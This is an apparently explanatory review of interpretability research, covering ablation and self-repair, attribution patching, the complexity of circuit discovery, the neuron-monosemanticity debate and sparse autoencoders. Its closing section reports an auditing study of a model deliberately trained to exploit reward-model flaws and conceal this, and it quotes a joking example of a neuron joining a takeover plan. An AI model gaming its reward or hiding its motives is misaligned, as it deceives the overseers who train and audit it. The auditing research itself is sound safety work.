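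The capped sum suggests that the two accounts are closer than they sound. If $b$ stays at 1 while $a$ falls gradually from 1 to 0, the contribution of $b$, meaning the output with it minus the output without it, is $1 - a$, which rises in a straight line from zero. So $b$ looks dormant in the intact network, where $a = 1$, even though it does the same thing at every value of $a$.

It is less certain that one rule covers every case. Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 units because the units' weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the sample is not random. In the task with Mary and John, *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the self-repair to two heads that suppress whichever name the model is about to predict, and suppress it less when the prediction weakens. This fits the idea of a standing counterweight. But in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*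 (2026) found that such heads account for only part of the recovery. With ten heads ablated, other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 points of score that the model recovered.

A small drop in performance after ablation does not show that the ablated part is unimportant. When Han and colleagues ablated language neurons, they measured the loss that the rest of the model could not make up for, so the neurons may have had a larger role in the intact model.

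Gong and colleagues prove that studying parts one at a time, however carefully, cannot solve this problem. In some networks, a backup and a useless part have the same activation, slope and ablation effect as long as the main part is in place. The capped sum becomes such a network if we add a third unit $c$, also at 1, with an output weight of 0. These measurements can't distinguish $b$ from $c$ until $a$ is removed.

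To address this, they ablate each of the other 141 heads twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the main heads are removed. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. However, this method requires already knowing which main heads to remove.

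### Estimating effects from slopes

Each of these experiments needs a new run of the network for every part removed. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token text in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model from 2022. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects with a technique called attribution patching. They calculate the slope of the model's score with respect to every activation, which takes only one backward pass, and multiply each slope by how much the activation would change.

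The slope estimate fails completely in the capped sum. At $a + b = 2$ the output is flat, so the slope is zero and both units get an estimate of zero. The estimate can also be wrong where the output is only nearly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the function $1 - e^{-5x}$. Taking $x$ from 1 to 0 changes it by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is 0.034, so the estimate is about thirty times too small. Attention heads have the same problem, because softmax flattens out once a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. Kramár and colleagues found that this explained many of the parts that the estimates missed in Pythia-12B. They missed far fewer when they recalculated the softmax exactly and used slopes for the rest.

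Estimates also fail when two effects nearly cancel. Say a neuron raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the total comes out at 0.01 and the neuron drops down the ranking. The work on self-repair describes later layers counteracting earlier ones, so such cases are probably not rare.

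Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with the effects of real interventions in 14 combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components that mattered most, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by its estimated effect. The error came mainly from non-linearity in the layers after the component, so you cannot predict it by inspecting the component.

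They improve the estimate by adding the next term of the Taylor series. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $M$ the model's score, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change, then

$$\Delta M \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

On the task with the two names, a refined version of this correction cut the error in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 3.5%, but on factual questions the error only fell from 53% to 49%. The correction also deals with one component at a time, so it misses effects like the extra 1 that came from doubling both $v$ and $w$. Including those effects would take a separate term for each pair of components, and there are far too many pairs to calculate them all.

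Slopes can mislead about parameters as well as activations. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, and ranked their heads and MLPs both by the slope of the loss with respect to their weights and by ablation. The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversing, with a correlation of 0.72, but for sorting the correlation averaged 0.27 over ten training runs. Some parts with steep slopes seemed dispensable, because removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye calls this a fourteenfold excess. That overstates the effect, because it compares the joint drop with the drop from removing a single part and not with the sum of the single drops, but the parts are still clearly redundant.

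### How hard it is to find a circuit

Testing interacting parts thoroughly means testing them in combination. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and there are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets of heads to remove. The 72 million neurons of DeepSeek-V4-Pro form 2.6 quadrillion pairs.

A clever search might avoid going through all of these. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied when an efficient search can exist for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of layers of neurons. They treated a circuit as a subset of the neurons, with the rest set to zero. The table gives some of their results, for a single input and for all possible inputs.

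| Question | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can at most $u$ neurons give the network's output on their own? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Is there a set of at most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a circuit that works, and one neuron it cannot do without | efficient | open |
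| Which neurons respond to one list of inputs and not to another? | efficient | open |

A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is easy to check but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. For coNP-complete problems, a proposed counterexample is easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that neither kind can be solved efficiently, and that $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder still. So matching a network on every input is probably harder than matching it on one, which may help explain why circuits that look right on a set of test sentences often fail on others.

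Restricting the search to small circuits does not help much. Finding a circuit of three neurons among $n$ takes about $n^3/6$ trials, and the exponent rises with the size of the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption, that no method avoids this kind of growth in general, even for shallow networks, and that no efficient method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

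The problem in the fourth row of the table is easy because a binary search can solve it. Suppose we switch off the neurons one by one, in any order. The output is right with all of them on and wrong with all of them off, so at some point switching off one more neuron turns it from right to wrong. Repeatedly halving the interval finds such a point in about 20 runs for a million neurons. The neurons still on just before that point form a working circuit, which fails without the next neuron in the order but may not need the others. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods, which remove one component at a time as long as the output barely changes, in effect solve this easier problem. The circuits they find may well contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

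An earlier paper, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), found a similar pattern in questions about inputs. The smallest change to an input that would reverse a model's decision can be found efficiently for linear models and decision trees, but finding it is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. This fits the common opinion that neural networks are harder to explain, although linear models were just as hard on another question, counting how many inputs with certain features the model accepts.

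### The objection from trained networks

These results are about the worst case. To prove that a problem is hard, theorists typically translate a known hard problem into the weights of a network, and training may never produce a network like that. Software also routinely solves instances of NP-complete problems, because the cases that come up in practice often have structure it can exploit. If only a small share of a language model's neurons matters for any one token, the search might be much easier than in the worst case.

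Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often find circuits that disagree with one another or fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. This evidence seems weak, because the methods could be failing for other reasons, such as misleading slopes, in networks where a better method would succeed.

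A stronger reply is that someone has to find the structure first. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows the difference this makes when checking which inputs a system can do without. Given only a compact program that computes the answers, checking that even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete. Simas then studies a classifier of handwritten digits that takes an image as 16 blocks with four possible values each, which allows about 4.3 billion images. The classifier is built from decision trees, whose branches divide the images into groups with the same prediction, so Simas could check all the images without going through them one by one. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 test images, but 15 were needed over all possible images. A language model does not come with such a division, and interpretability researchers are trying to work one out.

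The hardness results therefore rule out a general method that is sure to work on any network. Researchers may still find the right circuit in a particular network, but they have to show separately that it is right.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues do this for small image classifiers. Researchers normally test a circuit by running it and the full network on the same sample inputs and comparing the outputs. Hadad's team joins the two into one larger network with a shared input and gives it to a verifier, a program that can prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount anywhere in a region around the chosen images. To find a circuit, the team starts with the whole network and goes through its components in turn, removing each one if the verifier can still prove agreement without it.

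They applied this to four networks with between 8 and 72 components, which were single neurons in one network and image filters in the others. The network that recognises handwritten digits has 31 neurons and 10,479 parameters. For this network, the search took about ten minutes per circuit and kept 16 neurons on average. The same search with ordinary sampling took a third of a second and kept 13, but only 19% of those circuits stayed close to the network throughout the region.

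Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, so the team can also reasonably require the circuit to work for any values the removed parts could naturally take. If the circuit must also meet the requirement on inputs, and the range of values is wide enough, adding parts to a working circuit can never break it. This rules out cases like the two cancelling copies of $x_1$, so removing one part at a time leads to a circuit from which no other part or group of parts can be removed. That circuit may still not be the smallest. In the capped sum, $a$ alone and $b$ alone are both minimal circuits, and the procedure returns whichever it does not try to remove first.

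For the network with 72 filters, which sorts photographs into ten classes, it took about 90 minutes per circuit to prove that the circuit works whatever the removed parts do. These circuits kept 66 filters on average, about nine-tenths of the total, so they explain very little even though they are correct. None of the four networks has more than about 300,000 parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than five million times as many. Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, but they expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

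## Whether single neurons carry meaning

Hadad and colleagues' circuits show which neurons a small network needs to recognise a handwritten digit, but not what those neurons detect. A list of neurons only helps a scientist if someone can say what each one does. For several years, most researchers thought this was usually impossible, because each neuron seemed to do several unrelated things. In the autumn of 2026, researchers at the companies Goodfire and Anthropic presented evidence that most neurons are much easier to describe than previously thought, and other researchers disputed it within weeks.

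### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the simplest way a network could represent a feature, or property of the input, which is with a single neuron. For example, a neuron would have a large activation whenever the current word is "blue" and an activation near zero otherwise, and changing the activation would make the model more or less likely to write about blue things. Such a neuron is called monosemantic, while one that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic.

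One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature would have its own direction, a pattern of activations across many neurons, and the directions would overlap slightly. Each neuron would then take part in many patterns and so respond to many things.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two features. One feature raises both activations by 0.7, and the other raises the first activation by 0.7 and lowers the second by 0.7. Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition, because there are as many neurons as features. Adding the two activations isolates one feature and subtracting them isolates the other, without the error that is unavoidable when there are more features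 than neurons.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting example of superposition has three features and only two numbers to store them in. Each feature gets a vector of length 1, and the three vectors point 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The network stores an input by adding up the vectors of the features present in it. It reads a feature back by multiplying each of the two stored numbers by the matching entry in that feature's vector and adding the products.

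| Features present | Stored numbers | Read-outs for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the ReLU removes the two negative read-outs and the network recovers the feature exactly. When two are present, it recovers both at half strength. When all three are present, their vectors cancel and it recovers nothing. Neither stored number means anything by itself. The first is 1 for feature 1 and −½ for each of the others, so someone who studied only this number would call it polysemantic.

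This kind of storage pays off only if the features rarely occur together. Suppose that each one is present with probability $p$, independently of the others. The result is wrong whenever two or three are present, which has the probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

The network could instead keep two features exactly and ignore the third, and would then be wrong with probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.01, superposition fails on 0.03% of inputs, while ignoring a feature fails on 1%. At $p = \tfrac12$ both fail on half of the inputs, and at higher $p$ superposition fails more often.

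Elhage and colleagues studied this in 2022 with small networks trained to compress and recover features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one of these networks for lay readers, which had to store 400 features with 30 neurons. When features often occurred together, the networks stored about as many as they had neurons and dropped the rest. When features were rare, the networks stored more, and the vectors representing them formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

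Most properties of text are rare in this sense, since hardly any sentence is about both knot theory and chest pain. A language model also has many more than two dimensions. Two random directions in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's running vector, which has 7,168 numbers, typically overlap by about 0.012, compared with ½ in the example. The errors from different features partly cancel, so with a hundred other features present, the total error in a read-out is typically about 0.12.

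### The evidence up to 2023

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported in 2020 that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation that cats and cars have no relevant property in common, as far as anyone could tell, and the neuron ended up with two unrelated features.

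Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Anthropic (2023) rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The paper concluded that neurons, though the most natural unit of a network's computation, are not a natural unit for human understanding. Also in 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to describe what each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL responds to, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations. By the project's most generous measure, 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

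Many researchers then turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites the language model's activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers made this change because they thought single neurons didn't correspond to single concepts, which was still the common view in September 2026. That month, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounted how researchers had looked for one neuron per concept and quickly learned that nothing like that existed.

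### Cammarata's case against superposition

On October 15, 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejected much of this evidence, including his own. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. This also explains the neuron's other responses. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

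Another classic piece of evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector feeds into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could read it back, as in the example with three vectors. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

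He also retrained InceptionV1, keeping its size and training data but changing the architecture in ways that researchers have since developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. In the new network, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions of it across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car. If networks dealt with a lack of room through superposition, the neurons in the smaller versions should have mixed more unrelated things.

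This is a good experiment because the two hypotheses predict different results, but it is weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into only 1,000 categories, so it may not need more features than it has neurons.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who sees only the first and the last will think they are unrelated.

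Cammarata's main estimate for language models comes from audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be strongly positive or strongly negative in most current models because the neuron multiplies two weighted sums. A positive activation adds the neuron's output weights to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts them.

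Counting poles gives a higher share with a single meaning than counting neurons would, so "90% of poles" doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have one meaning. If a neuron responds to French text with a positive activation and to baseball with a negative one, it counts as two poles with one meaning each, although most people would call the neuron polysemantic. The reason for counting poles separately is that adding a vector and subtracting it have opposite effects on later layers.

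*I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, points out that comparing 1.7% in 2023 with 90% in 2026 is also misleading, because the models and the criteria were different. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata used modern AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. He found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. But the 2023 project measured how well a description predicted activations, while the new figure counts neurons that have one main meaning, so part of the increase may come from an easier test.

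Better tools probably account for some of it too. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that mostly responded to "pr" but also to Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. Someone who could read neither would have classified this neuron as polysemantic.

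### Ablating weak activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed up the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They tested how much Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, depends on weak activations. On each token they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts used for that token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss was initially 2.0, the model typically gave the correct token about 6% less probability.

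*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes models that Anthropic trained with an activation function that discouraged superposition. The team came to think that some superposition might have survived in the smaller activations. If a large share of the model's information were there, zeroing the weak activations should have done more damage than it did. However, an average over all text can hide a large loss on a few rare kinds of text.

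Sparsity alone doesn't show that a neuron has a single meaning. A neuron could be weak on 92% of tokens and respond to ten unrelated things on the other 8%. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They then grouped each neuron's activations into modes, each with its own function. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for instance, has a Colorado mode and a rare tornado mode. The team says some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

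They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in three ways. In one, a judge model given only a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. Even a description as broad as "places in the American West" would separate most passages that activate a Colorado neuron from random text, which rarely mentions any such place. The share of the judge's picks that are correct also depends on how common the passages are. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, only about 2% of the passages it picks out of ordinary text would be correct.

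The team's simulation test was harder. A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these predictions. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. The unrepaired damage shows that the descriptions leave out something the network uses.

The agents also wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence for their descriptions of the neurons, since a description that only listed what the agents had already seen would be unlikely to lead to a stronger example. But this evidence covers only the neurons' strongest activations, and a neuron can have a second, weaker function that the new texts do not reveal.

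### What a neuron adds to the stream

All these descriptions start from the texts that activate a neuron, but as the exclusive-or example showed, a neuron's activations alone do not determine what it is for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore looked at what each neuron contributes to the output. A neuron's output weights are fixed, so the vector it adds differs between texts only in size and sign. They translated these vectors into words.

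One example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. It is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons, as Geva and colleagues' results might suggest, and still be interpretable.

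A neuron's output can be readable and still explain little. Knowing that the neuron adds "John" does not show how the model can name the author of the fourth Gospel. That also requires knowing why the neuron is active on that text, and the answer is again a mixture of Gospels and passwords. Tracing both the inputs and the outputs of a neuron, as Tigges and colleagues do, seems better for this purpose.

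In a companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The political scientist with the newspaper articles would therefore probably do better to train a classifier if she already has a few thousand labels. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to steer a model's behaviour, about as successfully as methods that need training.

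### Neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. On November 28, the user inneratom-ai (2026) posted *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* on the forum LessWrong, with the same kind of measurement for 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

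In all four families of dense models (those without a mixture of experts), larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Google's Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token is still about twenty times higher.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
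|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, a nearly complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token would involve 286,000 neurons. Nobody can read such an account, although a program might search it. The budget may explain only a little of the twentyfold rise. Larger models have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount and the test becomes somewhat stricter.

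The study also qualifies the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The 7.8% figure leaves out the expert that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together works better than their rule, and the model then needs 12% of them.

Mixture-of-experts models add another complication because they sort tokens among groups of neurons, called experts, before those neurons process them. Neurons in the experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But in two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied,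 the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai has not run the k-means comparison on it.

These measurements don't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because they count how many neurons a model needs and don't test what the neurons mean. A neuron can have one clear job even in a model that needs 286,000 neurons at a time.

### Disagreements about facts and about concepts

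Researchers disagree about whether language models use superposition at all, and where. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream of a typical model but not in the MLP neurons. Superposition would be more useful in the stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 72 million neurons write to four streams of 7,168 numbers each. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. A method that splits a model's parameters into components also found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. If she is right, Cammarata can be right about neurons, but researchers will still need other tools to read the residual stream.

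Researchers could help settle this by training small language models of different sizes on the same text, as Cammarata did with InceptionV1, and checking whether the neurons of the smaller ones cover broader concepts or mix unrelated ones. People outside Goodfire also need to test the 90% figure, and inneratom-ai has announced a test.

Other disagreements are about what counts as one concept. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to make clear that the famous neuron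 does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. So even if the two sides agree on which images activate the neuron, they can disagree about whether it has one meaning.

Cammarata partly accepts this. He says the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation you count. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. You can call this one job with offshoots or three jobs, and he doesn't think the exact number matters much. Counting only strong activations, he finds that about 97% of the neurons in his small, closely studied samples are not arbitrary mixtures.

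A general definition of a concept does not settle such cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and allows for concepts that only machines use. The V shape is a concept by this definition, but a mixture that people have no word for might be one too.

A description of a neuron is useful to a scientist if it correctly predicts new cases, whether or not everyone agrees that it names a single concept. For example, "cats and cars" fits the images that researchers first looked at, but gives no reason to expect the neuron to respond to a pool table. "V shapes" predicts that response, and also predicts that a snail's shell will not activate the neuron. However, a description can be so broad that it would fit almost any result, which is why tests in which a model has to predict how strongly a neuron fires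 are more informative than a count of neurons with a single function.

Nanda has another objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the descriptions. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but can hardly guarantee that they understand all of it. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

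Some groups of neurons are already understandable. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons in six layers that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Researchers can remove all the MLP computation in those layers except these six neurons and four others that are always active, and the prediction barely changes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders. Both results concern behaviours that researchers could isolate and test. They do not rule out an unexpected combination like Nanda's, because nobody has a way to check every combination.

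## Extracting features and turning activations into words

A single number in the residual stream means little by itself, so researchers look for directions. Some methods learn a large dictionary of directions, which people then have to interpret. Others translate a vector directly into words.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of numbers $z$, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

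$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, with length 1, and $z_i$ is how much of direction $i$ to add. The dictionary has many more entries than $x$ has numbers. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

so it charges for the error and also for every entry in use, at a price of $\lambda$.

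The three directions in two dimensions from the previous section show why the penalty is necessary. The network stored features 1 and 2 together as (½, 0.87). If the dictionary holds the three directions, the list (1, 1, 0) rebuilds this vector exactly, but so do (2, 2, 1) and (5, 5, 4), because the three directions add up to zero. All three lists have the same error, but their entries add up to 2, 5 and 14, so the penalty favours the first, which includes only the two features actually present.

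But the encoder has only one step, so it may not find that list. If its weights are the three directions, it returns (½, ½, 0), and the decoder rebuilds a vector half as long as it should be. The penalty adds another error. For a single feature of strength 1, the loss is $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. Some newer designs avoid this second error by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries.

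A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but its encoder reads the vector that goes into an MLP, and its decoder predicts what the MLP adds to the stream. It therefore substitutes for one step of the computation, while a sparse autoencoder describes the state of the network at one point. For each entry, you can see which input direction activates it and which output direction it adds. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry can also contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs. Researchers use these transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model reached an answer. However, a transcoder is trained only to match the MLP's output, so it may compute that output by different steps.

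### Dictionaries in production models

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token. Many entries were easy to describe, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the team fixed this entry at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Changing the entry therefore affects the output, although its value never gets that high in ordinary use. In the same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4.

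Both projects left a good deal unexplained. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. When Gao's team replaced GPT-4's activations with their dictionary's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionaries also lacked entries for some facts the model could recall. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton's team found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

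The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. One entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. The number of entries for a topic therefore reflects the dictionary size the researchers chose as well as the model.

Feature absorption is a worse problem, because it makes a description wrong without any sign of the error. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes it. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. Both are present on the word "short", and using a separate dictionary entry for each adds 2 to the penalty. If the entry for "short" instead points along the sum of the two directions, that entry alone represents both and adds only 1.41. Training therefore tends to fold the general feature into the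 specific one. The entry for "starts with S" then responds to most words that start with S but not to "short", and someone who reads only the texts that activate it will never see the exception.

Two dictionaries for the same model can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 entries on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting values. Only about 30% of the entries turned up in both runs. A scientist who finds an interesting entry should check that it appears in a second dictionary before treating it as a fact about the model.

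Heap and colleagues (2025) tested whether good descriptions show that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random parameters, then used a standard automatic procedure to describe each entry and score how well the description predicts the entry's activations. The scores were similar for both. A random network still gives the same word similar vectors each time, and the words come from real text, so an entry that responds to "football" is easy to find and describe. A high score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for a random network.

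### Competition from simple probes

A probe is a classifier that reads activations. In the usual, linear form, researchers collect activations from texts that they have labelled, for instance as harmful or harmless requests, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for one group and close to 0 for the other. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported such a comparison for harmful requests. Probes on the plain activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that were not in the training data. Classifiers that could use only a few dictionary entries did clearly worse on the new kinds. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

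A probe needs labels, so it can find only what somebody already suspects, and it shows only that the information is present. A dictionary should have the advantage when nobody knows what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested this and found that a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help an AI agent discover a model's hidden motive in any of the set-ups. Researchers had deliberately trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit known flaws in a reward model (a program that grades answers during training) and to conceal this. The sparse autoencoder had entries for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. An earlier study had found that dictionaries did help if their training data included the documents that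 had taught the model about the flaws, but an auditor of a real model may not have those documents.

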